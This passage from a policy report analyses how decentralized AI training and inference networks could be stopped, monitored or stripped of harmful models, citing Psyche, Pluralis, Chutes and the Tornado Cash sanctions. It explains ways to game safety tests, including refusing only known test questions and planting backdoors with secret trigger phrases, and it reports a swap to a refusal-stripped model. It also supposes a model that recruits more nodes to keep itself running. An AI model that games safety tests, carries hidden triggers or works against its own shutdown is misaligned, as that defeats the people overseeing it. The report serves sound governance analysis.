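Testing whole checkpoints is more practical. Psyche already stops between epochs to save the model, so a run's creator could require each checkpoint to pass a test before the next epoch starts. A failed test would show that the run had gone wrong, but not who caused it. The creator would still decide whether to continue, and a creator who wanted a dangerous model could leave the test out.

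Safety rules are easiest to add to reinforcement learning, because it already grades each answer. INTELLECT-2 gave correct answers a reward of 1 and incorrect answers 0. A similar run could include requests for malware and reward the model for refusing them. But while anyone can easily recheck a math answer, a person or another model has to judge whether a reply is a refusal, and they sometimes get it wrong. A worker could also report a refusal that never happened, unless the network checked the grades.

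The company that started each of these runs would have chosen the test. On Bittensor, a subnet's owner could write it into the scoring software, and a new owner could remove it after a takeover. Software that penalizes knowledge of nerve agents could also be used to penalize knowledge of a banned political party, and node operators who want to get paid would have a reason to go along.

Nodes could also cheat on the test:

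- If the test questions are public, a node can teach the model to refuse exactly those questions. If they are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the validator graded honestly. A validator could publish a fingerprint of the questions before a round and the questions themselves afterwards, but it would need new ones each time.
- Under the formula above, a node can make up for harm with good predictions. If λ is 2, an update with G = 10 still gets a positive score with H = 4. A firm limit on H would prevent this.
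- A node can plant a backdoor, which is harmful behavior that appears only when a user types a secret phrase. Ordinary test questions would not contain the phrase, so the model would pass.

Even a perfect test would cover the model only until somebody downloaded it and trained it further.

### The No-Off Problem

In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), Alexander Long of Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, names the problem of stopping a network that nobody controls. He considers a network that pays its participants in shares of the model they train. If the model turned out to be dangerous, a small group of people could not shut it down as they could a data center. The model would keep running as long as enough nodes stayed online to hold it, and Long worries that a model able to influence people could recruit more nodes.

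Financial incentives make a run even harder to stop. A very capable model would earn a lot, so existing participants would have to give up that income, and newcomers would have to turn down the chance to replace them. Node operators face the same conflict of interest when they vote on a ban, but here everyone would have to agree within a short time.

A large minority of nodes might still damage a training run by leaving, even if the rest stayed, at least until other nodes replaced them. In simulations described in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, a model learned almost exactly as well when 86% of updates arrived in time as when all did, but its quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% did.

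Long also describes an emergency measure that outsiders could use to disrupt a run. Some networks would check only a sample of the work and confiscate the stake of anyone caught cheating. A government could repeatedly join such a network and submit bad updates on purpose, accepting the losses. If each node stakes $10,000 and the network checks 5% of updates, a bad update costs $500 on average, and 10,000 of them cost $5 million. A government could afford that to stop a run it believed was dangerous, but a competitor could also afford it to ruin a harmless one.

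If a network could check every update efficiently, it would keep out the bad updates an outsider might submit to stop a training run. Long thinks physical measures, such as cutting communication lines, might then be the only option left. Better verification, which honest participants need, would therefore take away this means of stopping the run.

Long calls this the most serious long-term risk of the approach but still argues that decentralized training would lower the overall risk from advanced AI, for four main reasons:

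- A few companies would have less power over a technology that many people depend on.
- Companies would have less reason to race, because they could train a larger model together than any of them could alone.
- Everyone could see the data and training methods, so nobody could secretly build in harmful behavior.
- Nobody could take the weights away and strip out the safeguards, because the network would never give anyone the whole model.

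The argument about races depends on networks outgrowing the largest companies, and none has come close. Kryś and colleagues expect the companies to stay ahead because the companies can adopt any useful method that decentralized projects invent.

Long's claim about transparency is too strong. Public data shows what the run's creator meant the model to learn, but a node could still submit an update that plants a backdoor, and Nous left open how much such a node could do. The data is also not always public, since Nous says that participants in Psyche can keep theirs private by running their own data servers. Long's point works better as a comparison, because outsiders know even less about how companies train their models.

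Kryś and colleagues worry more about losing the ability to intervene. Anyone can copy an open model, but running one for many customers still takes specialized chips, which are mostly in large data centers that a government can find. Training or running models across a true peer-to-peer network could remove that means of control and leave nobody obvious to hold responsible. They also warn that the new methods make it easier to split one large run among several cloud providers, so that none of them sees the whole run.

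They do not conclude that decentralized AI is bad on balance. It could spread power more widely and train on private data that never leaves its owner. They suggest judging it by the risk it adds to what already exists. If its models stay far behind the leading ones, governments may not need to step in.

Long's ownership shares matter a lot to this disagreement because they are meant to attract enough computers to compete with the largest companies. A small volunteer network would be hard to shut down but would do little harm. If the network grew as large as Long hopes, it would also have the most participants with money to lose from a shutdown.

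Each of these runs had a company that could have stopped it, so the No-Off Problem is so far mostly a prediction about training. But developers are removing the central parts of these systems. Jaghouar and colleagues planned to replace Prime Intellect's central services with a peer-to-peer system. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* reports that in a September 2026 test with a 13-billion-parameter model, nodes passed their work directly to one another and no longer sent it through central computers.

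### Models that nobody holds whole

Long's claim that nobody could strip out the safeguards depends on what he calls an unextractable model. The network splits the weights among many nodes, and customers can use the model only through the network. By his definition, no person or group can assemble a usable copy without using more computing power than it would take to train the model from scratch.

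Nobody seems to have built a large model that meets this definition. Agora splits a model into stages, but Pluralis had nodes in every stage and saved the checkpoints. According to Pluralis Research's *Contributor Join Flow*, a newcomer identifies itself with a Hugging Face account, and the company's service then assigns it a stage and gives it a link to that stage's saved weights.

Someone with enough accounts might collect the pieces. Consider a network that splits a model into s stages and gives each newcomer one at random. The average number of times a person has to join before receiving every stage is

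s × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/s)

With seven stages, this comes to about 18. The person could leave after each download, though the network might notice. The pieces would also have to come from about the same point in training to fit together well. In the Pluralis-8B run, the company kept the first and last stages on its own machines, so contributors could not have collected those stages this way. That protection relied on the company, and an unextractable model is supposed to avoid that reliance.

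Splitting a model makes it easier to shut down by removing nodes. A network in which every node has a full copy can keep the model running with a single node, whereas a split model needs at least one node for every stage. Let q be the chance that any given node goes offline in a crackdown and r the number of nodes holding each stage. If nodes go offline independently, the chance that a model with s stages survives is

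(1 − q^r)^s

The table compares two networks of 56 nodes. In one, each node holds one of the model's seven stages, and each stage has eight copies. In the other, every node holds the whole model.

| Share of nodes shut down | Split model survives | Fully copied model survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | Almost certain |
| 75% | 48% | Almost certain |
| 90% | 2% | 99.7% |

Someone who knew which nodes held which stage could stop the run by shutting down only eight nodes, enough to remove one stage. The run could not resume unless someone had saved a copy of that stage, so an unextractable model could be lost for good. Stopping Covenant's run, by contrast, would have left its checkpoints on strangers' computers.

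Persuading people to stop running a dangerous model is harder when the model is split across nodes. Each node operator runs only a seventh of it and may feel little responsibility for what the whole does. Outside researchers could not examine the weights, so they would have to rely on the answers the network gave them, and its operators might be reluctant to help if they feared losing customers. Changing the model would require agreement among its owners, so a repair could be as slow as a malicious change.

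Avraham and colleagues want training on Pluralis's Agora system to continue at a lower speed if a government suddenly cancels contracts for cloud GPUs, which is one reason Agora accepts home computers. They have not yet built defenses against nodes that join to sabotage a run, so Long's emergency measure might work on Agora, although Pluralis could expel the saboteurs as it found them.

The Pluralis-8B run would probably have failed if Pluralis Research had withdrawn. At one point during the run, a Pluralis dashboard showed the company's own machines supplying 92% of the computing power.

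### How large an internet run can get

The danger from a run that nobody can stop depends on how capable its model could become, and that depends partly on how much computing power the run can gather. A common rule of thumb for the number of calculations in a training run is

6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. The table applies this rule to the runs that trained a model from scratch and compares them with the largest Llama 3 model, for which Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations in 2024.

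| Run | Calculations | Compared with the largest Llama 3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | About 1/1,500 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | About 1/630 |
| Psyche Consilience, at 1.2 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10²³ | About 1/130 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 1/80 |

Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, got 65.6%. A model at that level adds little danger in 2026, when anyone can download far stronger ones.

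Internet connections limit how many nodes can work together. In Covenant's method, a node's update is about 2 gigabytes after compression, and every node downloads all the updates in the round, or about 39 gigabytes for 20 nodes. A run with as many GPUs as Meta used would have 2,048 nodes of eight GPUs each. Each node would have to download about 4 terabytes every 21 minutes, which requires a connection of roughly 25 gigabits per second. Pluralis expects its contributors to have connections of 0.2 to 1 gigabit per second.

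Streaming DiLoCo could reduce this traffic by having nodes exchange different parts of the model at different times while they continue training. Combined with less frequent exchanges and compression, this reduces the bandwidth a run needs by a factor of 100 compared with the simplest approach, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. Covenant's compression already saves a similar amount, so this would not close the gap by itself. A network could also save a great deal of traffic by having a few servers combine the updates and send out one result, but whoever ran the servers could then stop the run.

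Long is more optimistic because Bitcoin shows how much hardware people will set up if it pays. Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts of power on average in 2022, roughly 70 times what the 350,000 GPUs that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would use. But Bitcoin's machines do one simple calculation, hardly need to communicate, and can't train AI models. Companies' training runs are also growing. Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest will use 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, and 5 gigawatts is almost a third of what Bitcoin used.

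A decentralized project can avoid most of this work by starting from a strong model that someone else has released. INTELLECT-2 did so, and Prime Intellect completed several such training runs in two weeks. Kryś and colleagues think this later stage of training suits decentralized networks especially well because the nodes need to communicate less. They also cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, so the method was still unproven in 2025. If it improves, a small network could produce a dangerous model without a training run the size of Meta's.

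## Removing a model from an inference network

Inference networks mostly run models that others have trained and published. When a network stops serving one of these models, the model still exists, and customers can look for it elsewhere. How many customers lose access depends on who acts: the company that lists the model, a gateway that forwards requests, the node owners, or the website that stores the weights.

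Chutes, an inference service on Bittensor's subnet 64, has published enough about its rules and software for an outsider to follow a model's removal step by step. *Confidential Compute for AI Inference* (2025), published by Chutes, describes the service's node operators as "anonymous and permissionless". But customers sign up with Chutes Global Corp., a Delaware corporation, according to Chutes' *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on November 1.

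### What Chutes can switch off

A customer picks a model from the Chutes catalogue and sends a request to the company's gateway, which forwards it to a machine running that model. Models marked as confidential run inside TEEs on machines that independent operators supply. Chutes calls every other model a Standard Model, and an outside company may run it on its own servers. Customers can also deploy their own code and models, known as User Chutes, for other people to use. The outside companies seem to be a recent addition, since in August *Last Week in Chutes* (Khan, 2026) still described every model as running inside a TEE.

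Chutes can delete the listing of a model that writes working malware for anyone who asks, since its terms let it retire any model at any time. It has used this power to save money. In February 2026 it removed at least four large models from its $3-a-month plan (Agar 2026, *Community Announcement*). Agar reported in *Please excuse our absence from Proof of Talk in Paris* that Chutes had also dropped many public models while moving the service into TEEs. There seems to be no public record of Chutes removing a model because it was harmful.

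Someone could then deploy the same weights as a User Chute. Chutes may disable any User Chute it reasonably believes breaks its rules or the law, or puts anyone at risk, and may suspend the account behind it. But Chutes does not review User Chutes before other people use them, and accepts no duty to monitor what customers do.

An outside company that runs one of Chutes' Standard Models can refuse individual requests, require Chutes to drop the model with little or no notice, or have a customer suspended immediately. These companies' rules are also stricter than the rules for confidential models. For example, customers may not use a Standard Model for any sexually explicit content, while the terms for confidential models single out sexual content involving children or real people who have not consented. Someone with a complaint may not know which company to contact, because Chutes gives the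 list of companies only to certain business customers.

Independent gateways can cut off far more people than a single inference service can. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many competing services, disconnected three of them in November 2026 after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and caught someone using them. One of the three was apparently Phala, which runs models only in TEEs. Miller (2026) found in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that Phala had been receiving 40 to 75 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter, most of its traffic, and that this fell to zero after November 11. OpenRouter acted over leaked data, but it could also disconnect a service for hosting a malware model. Phala could still sell directly to customers.

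### Checks on the nodes

Chutes' TEE nodes run only software that the company has packaged and signed with its own key, according to Chutes' *Security/Integrity*. The company's validator also asks nodes, at random times, for a fingerprint of a random slice of the model file and compares it with the approved version. If a share f of the slices differ, the chance that n checks catch a substitute is

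1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a tenth of the file differs from the approved one, 22 checks catch it about 90% of the time. A dishonest node could keep the approved file just to answer these checks, so Chutes also verifies each token of output against the model that was supposed to produce it. Nodes that fail a check lose their place in the network.

Chutes built these checks to stop nodes from saving money by running a cheaper model, but they would also stop a node from putting a banned model back under a permitted name. Such a swap is easy to make. Between November 8 and 10, 2026, an intruder at Prime Intellect, which also sells inference, replaced one of its models with a public copy that somebody had altered to stop it from refusing requests. The copy answered customers for about 53 hours, according to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026).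 On one set of 313 harmful requests, the original refused 304 and the copy refused 2. Its scores on ordinary tests did not change, so customers had little reason to notice. Prime Intellect keeps no request logs, so it could not tell what people had used the copy for and advised customers who relied on the refusals to review their own outputs.

The same checks prevent node owners from filtering requests. An owner who doesn't want to produce malware cannot add a filter to the signed software, and can presumably only decline to host the model. Anyone with a suitable machine can join Chutes, but one company controls the catalogue, the gateway and the signing key, so it can remove a model from the whole service.

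Chutes says it wants to change this. Khan describes a planned federation of service providers in different countries that would all use the same GPUs. If one country restricted a model, the provider there would stop serving it and pass its share of the computing capacity to a provider that could lawfully continue. A removal that now affects every customer would affect only that provider's customers. As of August, Chutes had not shown the federation running. Even without the federation, someone who took over subnet 64 by locking up tokens could change the rules for paying the nodes, although the company would keep its website and signing key.

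### Networks with weaker centers

On Akash, a marketplace for rented computers, a customer posts the hardware it wants and providers bid for the job. The customer sends its software to the provider only after accepting a bid, so providers bid before they know what they will run. A provider that then finds a malware model on its machine can end the lease, but the customer can accept another provider's bid. The model would stay off Akash only if every provider refused it.

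AI Horde is a group of volunteers who generate images and text for one another for free. Control is partly centralized because a single server holds the queue of jobs. The server rejects prompts that appear to be requests for sexual images of children, and the volunteers' software checks finished images for the same content. Volunteers also choose which models to load, whether to accept sexual requests, and which words to ban. They can filter requests because their machines receive the prompts in readable form, which leaves users with little privacy.

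Petals splits each model among volunteers, and requests pass from machine to machine. According to Petals' *Run LLMs at home, BitTorrent-style*, Llama 2 70B runs at up to 6 tokens a second this way, which is enough for a conversation. Most volunteers receive only numbers from earlier layers, so they cannot easily filter requests by topic. The machines that run the first layers, however, can often reconstruct the text. A volunteer who objects to a model can stop serving it, but the model goes offline only if everyone else who holds the same part also stops.

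| Network | Who can refuse a job | Can node owners filter requests? | Who could drop a model for everyone | Known removals of a model for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | Chutes, or the outside company that runs the model | Not inside a TEE | Chutes | None; it has dropped models to save money |
| Akash | The provider, once it sees the software | Yes, usually | Nobody | None |
| AI Horde | The central server and each volunteer | Yes, by model, banned word or sexual content | The server's operator | None; it blocks individual requests |
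| Petals | Volunteers, by not serving the model | Barely | Nobody, unless everyone holding one part leaves | None |

The lack of known removals may mean that nobody has asked for one, that the networks don't publish them, or that the networks are too small to attract much attention. No known case shows how long a removal would take on any of the four networks.

The table also shows a trade-off between customers' privacy and node owners' discretion over safety. Chutes protects customers' privacy from node owners, so it has to make every safety decision itself. AI Horde lets a thousand node owners apply their own standards, but any of them could read what a customer asked.

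### Finding harm behind encryption

An operator has to find a harmful model before removing it, and encryption makes that harder. Chutes' TEEs are supposed to keep node owners from reading requests. In ordinary use, the company's gateway can still read requests briefly in memory, though it normally keeps no copy. Customers of some TEE models can add end-to-end encryption, which keeps the gateway from reading them too. The customer's device encrypts the prompt with the TEE's key, and the TEE decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it back.

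With end-to-end encryption turned on, Chutes can see where a request is going and how long it is, but not what it says. Agar's *End-to-End Encrypted AI Inference with Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives the example of a request with 50 tokens in the prompt and 200 in the answer. A request for malware and a request for a bread recipe could both have those lengths. Agar's *Private AI inference* points out that the encryption is optional and off by default, but somebody who plans to break the rules has good reason to turn it on.

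The protection can fail if someone physically tampers with a machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes such attacks. The post quotes researchers who advise against letting arbitrary strangers join a network as trusted nodes, which is how Chutes gets its machines. Software mistakes can also expose the data. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes flaws that Meta fixed in a similar service before launch. These weaknesses harm customers' privacy without improving safety, because the people who exploit them will not be looking for harmful requests to report.

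Chutes can still use several other sources of information, and each of them misses a lot.

**Reports from users.** The recipient of an abusive message in a messaging app can report it. *Privacy-preserving Moderation of Illegal Online Content* (Stockwell, Wake and colleagues, 2025) describes message franking, which lets the recipient prove who sent an encrypted message. This does little for inference, where the person who receives a harmful answer usually asked for it. The victim of a fake sexual image can complain, but may not be able to tell from the picture which network made it. Chutes takes reports by email. If it finds material that appears to show the sexual abuse of children, it alerts the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as US law requires.

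According to Chutes' *Privacy Policy*, the company keeps usage records for 24 months, including the time of each request, the model and the number of tokens. It keeps security logs, which include IP addresses, for 90 days. The usage records show which model an account used but not what for, so they can't establish what someone did with a general chatbot. They may come close to establishing it when the model does only one thing, such as making pictures of a particular woman.

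Because the model needs readable text, a filter could run next to it inside the TEE and block bad requests without showing them to anyone. Chutes does not describe such a filter for its encrypted service. If it added one, customers could check the certificate that a TEE produces for the software inside it. They could then verify exactly which filter was running before they sent a prompt, and avoid any machine that had one.

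Filters also make mistakes, and here nobody could correct them. Suppose a service gets 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them are serious attempts to get help with malware. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 90 bad requests and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. A service could tolerate blocking 10,000 harmless requests a day, but not suspending 10,000 customers. Normally a person would review the flagged requests. Stockwell and colleagues think automated moderation still needs an expert to do this, but on an encrypted service the expert could see the text only if the TEE released it, which would let the company read its customers' prompts.

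A filter could run on the customer's computer, which holds both the prompt and the answer in readable form. Stockwell and colleagues suggest that encrypted services try screening content before upload, using methods that compare a file with a database of known illegal material without revealing either. This might catch someone who uploads a known abuse image for a model to edit. It would miss an image that a model has just made, because no database contains it yet. Users could also avoid the filter easily, because Chutes' encryption software is open source and anyone could write a version without it.

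Chutes could test models without reading anyone's prompts, because encryption hides the requests but not the model. It packages and signs the software for every User Chute, and for public ones it shows the exact code and model version. So before signing, it could run its own test requests and refuse a model that readily writes malware or makes sexual images of a named person. These tests would work best on models built for one harmful purpose and worst on general models, most of which can be prompted to produce something harmful. They would also miss a model with a backdoor.

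Ansari similarly finds that, of 20 ways to monitor or control AI models while they run, 15 rely on technology already in commercial use but work only if whoever runs the model cooperates. That is mostly one company on Chutes today, and whichever provider the customer chose on Akash.

### Pressure from hosts and payment firms

Companies that never see a prompt can still force a change by refusing to do business. This happened to Civitai, a website where people share image models, in December 2023. Users could generate images on the site, and a company called OctoML did the computing on Amazon's servers. 404 Media reported that OctoML staff thought some of the images could count as child pornography. OctoML added a filter and then ended the relationship, as described in 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*.

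OctoML's filter was crude and in one test blocked the prompt "woman nude". Civitai's new filters were narrower. They blocked sexual prompts that named certain celebrities but still allowed sexual images of others. Another measure, meant to prevent sexual images of children, had been applied to over 1.4 million images by the evening of the day the investigation came out.

By that Saturday, four days after the investigation, Civitai had found a possible replacement for OctoML and told users that sexual images could be back the next day. OctoML had quickly cut off these images for all users without a court order, but perhaps only for a week. The filters that Civitai adopted under pressure may have mattered more, since changing hosts would not remove them.

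Payment companies can apply pressure for longer because there are fewer of them to choose from. In the spring of 2025, Civitai tightened its rules on extreme content to satisfy its card processor, and in May it banned models made to depict real people. The processor dropped Civitai that month anyway because the site still allowed other sexual content. Civitai then accepted cryptocurrency and other forms of payment for its credits. Only a few companies took part in the decision, which changed the rules for millions of users, many of whom had done nothing illegal.

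Chutes would be harder to pressure this way. It takes card payments through Stripe but also accepts TAO, and its nodes earn newly issued tokens that do not pass through a card network. Still, if Stripe dropped Chutes over a harmful model, Chutes would lose the customers who do not want to use cryptocurrency, probably including most businesses. This gives it a strong reason to remove the model, which a small network whose customers all pay in cryptocurrency would not have.

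### Copies that survive a removal

A company that has never released a model's weights can withdraw the model completely. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models for all users after a reported order from the US Department of Commerce, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026). Anthropic's customers had no copies they could keep using, whereas people do have copies of open models.

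The best evidence on how many copies people make comes from models that imitate real people. In a study published in 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 of these models on public sites, mostly Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and about 96% of the models depicted women. Making one took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

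That is an average of about 430 downloads per model. Some were repeat downloads, but a typical popular model was on hundreds of computers by the time Civitai banned it. In July 2025, two months after the ban, journalists found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where users had organized to save them. Nobody knows how many others went to private groups.

Let c be the number of people who have a copy and r the chance that any one of them posts it again. If they act independently, the chance that the model reappears is

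1 − (1 − r)ᶜ

The table assumes that r is 0.5%, which is only a guess.

| People with a copy | Chance that somebody posts it again |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 430 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

On these numbers, a quick removal has a good chance of lasting and a late one has almost none. Removal protects a private person better than a celebrity, whose admirers will have made more copies. But the person most likely to harass a private person with the model is the man who made it, and he already has a copy.

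The files would also fit on a single hard drive. Most models of this kind are small add-ons to a larger open model. At around 150 megabytes each, all 35,000 would take up a little over 5 terabytes.

Some storage systems make removal even harder. On IPFS, a file-sharing network, a file's address is computed from its contents. Anyone who has the file can supply it at that address, so a link can keep working after the original uploader deletes the file. The operators of the main public IPFS gateways keep a blocklist called Bad Bits, which other operators can choose to adopt. It lists scrambled versions of the addresses so nobody can use it as a directory of illegal files.

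Bad Bits blocks listed files for people who open them in an ordinary web browser through a gateway that uses the list. Someone who runs their own IPFS software can still get a listed file as long as one machine offers it. An uploader can also get around the list without changing the model's weights, because cutting the same file into pieces of a different size gives it a new address.

Some people are preparing for removals before they happen. In *LibreAGI*, Park (2026) examined a members-only archive of open models that runs on BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another. On November 30, 2026, its catalogue had 33 entries totaling 936 gigabytes. In 23 of them, somebody had removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Members earn credit for keeping copies available, and four times as much when theirs is the only copy left. The public catalogue contains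 the technical details anyone would need to restart sharing if the site closed.

All of the original files were still on Hugging Face on December 1, so the archive had not yet been needed to save any of them. Its members may also lose interest, as volunteers often do. But the extra credit goes to the models closest to disappearing, and removing a model from Hugging Face would give it higher priority for that credit.

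### One removal, day by day

This case is invented, but the powers and retention periods are the ones Chutes publishes. A man trains an add-on for an open image model on 30 photographs of a former colleague. He posts it on Hugging Face and deploys it on Chutes as a User Chute that makes sexual pictures of her. Forty people download the file.

On day 20, a friend shows her some of the pictures and tells her where they came from. She emails Chutes the same day with the subject line "Abuse Report". On day 22, Chutes disables the deployment and suspends the man's account. A law may set a deadline for this, but Chutes' own terms already forbid the pictures. Hugging Face deletes the file on day 23.

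| Who | What they lose | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Chutes customers who used the model | This deployment | Until somebody deploys another copy |
| The man who made it | His Chutes account | Until he opens another one |
| Chutes' node owners | Permission to run this software package | For good, unless Chutes signs it again |
| New visitors to Hugging Face | The public download | Until somebody uploads the file again |
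| Customers of other inference services | Nothing, if another copy is running there | – |
| The 40 people who downloaded the file | Nothing | – |
| People who already have the pictures | Nothing | – |

If the 40 downloaders behave as in the earlier calculation, there is an 18% chance that one of them posts the file again. The man himself is the larger problem. Suppose he needs a days to get a new copy running on Chutes and the company needs t days to find and disable it. Over time, the model is available for a share of

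t / (t + a)

of the days. If he takes 10 days and she needs 22 days to discover each copy and have it removed, it is available 69% of the time. If Chutes finds each new copy within 2 days, that falls to 17%, and he may give up.

Chutes could get to 2 days only by looking for the model itself. It could test each new User Chute for her face before signing it, but it would need photographs of her, and she would have to trust Chutes with them. The test would protect her only on Chutes.

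She may also want to know who else used the model. Chutes cannot read the encrypted requests, but the deployment made pictures of only one person, so its usage records would identify every account that requested them. Chutes keeps those records for 24 months, but it keeps the IP addresses that might connect the accounts to people for only 90 days. It will therefore delete the addresses from day 0 68 days after it disables the model, unless somebody has opened an investigation by then.

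## Whom courts and regulators can reach

If the woman in that example wants Chutes to keep the IP addresses, a court or a prosecutor has to send the company an order. An order works only if someone can receive it and carry it out.

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, argue that decentralized AI can create two gaps, either of which is enough to defeat ordinary regulation. In an accountability gap, the authorities have nobody to address, for example because an anonymous person launched a software agent that now pays its own bills. In an incapacitation gap, the authorities know who is responsible, but that person can no longer change or stop the system.

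The two gaps often occur separately. The man who deployed the sexual image model may never give his real name, but Chutes can still disable the model. A company that publishes open weights is easy to find, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers.

Their most extreme AI example is Spore.fun, whose agents run inside TEEs on Phala's network, issue their own tokens, pay for their own computing and launch new agents. Hu and Rong say the people who deployed the first agents cannot inspect them, take their money or shut them down. But a TEE does not stop the owner of a machine from unplugging it. Phala and the machine owners may therefore be able to act even if the agents' creators cannot, so a regulator would have to check every party before concluding that nobody can.

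### What sanctions did to Tornado Cash

Hu and Rong's main example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, the privacy service that US authorities sanctioned in 2022. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 1 ether, in a shared pool and receives a secret code. To withdraw the same sum to a new address later, the user proves that they know a valid code without revealing which one. The more people use a pool, the harder it is to match a withdrawal to a deposit.

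The developers could change the pools' programs at first. In 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, and since then nobody has been able to alter or remove the pools. The project's DAO, whose voting system an attacker captured in 2023, controls only optional features.

On August 8, 2022, the U.S. Treasury (2022) sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixing service, making it illegal for Americans to deal with it. The Treasury said people had used the service to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization. The $7 billion figure seems to count nearly all the money that had passed through the service, much of it lawful.

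Within days, the code-hosting site GitHub removed the code and suspended the developers' accounts, Circle froze about $75,000 of its dollar-backed tokens at the listed addresses, and the official website went offline. Volunteers put copies of the website on IPFS. In early 2024, users discovered that someone had hidden code in one copy to leak their secret codes.

Two studies measured the effect on the service itself.

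| | New York Fed study | University of Zurich study |
|---|---|---|
| Blockchains | Ethereum | Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon |
| Fall in use | About 72% fewer transactions | More than 90% within a month |
| Money in the Ethereum pools | Rose in all but the largest pool | Fell by over two-thirds within 18 months |
| After the sanctions ended | Not covered | Little or no recovery by June 2025 |

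The New York Fed's figures come from *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), and the Zurich figures from *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025). Both papers found a large and lasting fall in use. Some users may have moved to copies of the service, which the Zurich data leaves out, and others may have left for other reasons, since cryptocurrency prices were also falling in 2022. But activity dropped on all three chains in the same week, which suggests that the sanctions were the main cause.

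The two studies seem to contradict each other on how much money stayed in the pools. Part of the difference is that the largest Ethereum pool, which takes deposits of 100 ether, holds most of the money, so the total can fall while the smaller pools grow. The Zurich study's own counts also raise doubts about its two-thirds figure. Every deposit in a pool is the same size, so a pool's balance is

(deposits − withdrawals) × deposit size

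The 100-ether pool had 40,088 deposits and 38,794 withdrawals by June 2025, which leaves 129,400 ether. The same calculation for all four pools gives about 148,000 ether, compared with a little over 200,000 before the sanctions. Either a lot of ether returned after early 2024 or the loss was much smaller than two-thirds.

Some criminals also returned to Tornado Cash. In March 2024 the cryptocurrency-tracing company Elliptic reported that hackers it linked to the Lazarus Group had sent more than $23 million through the mixer. The sanctions probably discouraged law-abiding users more than the thieves they were meant to stop.

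Brownworth and colleagues found that cooperation with the Tornado Cash sanctions weakened with distance from the user. Users reacted most, followed by the builders that assemble Ethereum's blocks, and then by the validators that propose them. In August 2023 a federal court in Texas upheld the sanctions, and several large builders then stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Two builders assembled over half of the blocks that still included them. These blocks paid lower fees on average, so Brownworth and colleagues concluded that the holdouts were acting on principle.

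A mixer also hides its users less well when other people stop using it, because there are fewer deposits to hide among. Sanctions on an AI network could drive away lawful customers and reduce what its nodes earn, but a model that writes malware would work just as well for the customers who remained.

### The court ruling on code without an owner

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury and lost in a federal court in Texas in August 2023. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi reversed that decision on November 26, 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Willett (2024) wrote for the three judges.

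The sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and an owner can at least keep other people out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the pools, so they were not property and the Treasury could not block them. The Treasury replied that its regulations also cover contracts and services, but the judges held that the pools were neither. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains that the lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which, unlike the pools, has an owner.

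In January 2025 the Texas court ordered the sanctions reversed, according to The Block's *Treasury Department lifts sanctions on Tornado Cash*. The Treasury did not appeal, and removed Tornado Cash from its list on March 21. It described the removal as its own choice, which may leave it room to defend similar sanctions in other courts. OFAC (2025), the Treasury office that runs sanctions, kept one co-founder, Roman Semenov, on the list in the same notice.

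The users won their lawsuit, but the sanctions had lasted 31 months. Cristodaro and colleagues report a slight recovery in use after March 2025 in their summary, but their detailed results show no visible recovery. By then the lawsuit could not bring back a large number of users, which the service needed most.

The ruling covers only one law, and only programs that nobody can change. Willett pointed out that the developers could have disconnected the programs they still controlled. Bittensor's chain is more like those programs, because two of the Triumvirate's three signers can replace its software. The signers could hardly argue that nobody can keep a sanctioned subnet out.

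The decision also gives projects a reason to destroy their keys, because a program they still control is easier to sanction. A network that destroyed its keys could no longer respond to a dangerous model.

### The developers' criminal cases

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of Tornado Cash's three founders, two days after the sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. According to Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), the court found that people had laundered over $2 billion with the tool he built and maintained. According to Axios' *Tornado Cash developer convicted in The Netherlands* (2024), one of the judges called it "a tool intended for criminals".

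Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Tornado Cash developer sentenced to more than five years imprisonment* describes the prosecutors' argument that the developers could have done more to keep criminals from using the website. Because this argument concerned the gateway rather than the network behind it, the prosecutors did not need to show that Pertsev could switch off the pools.

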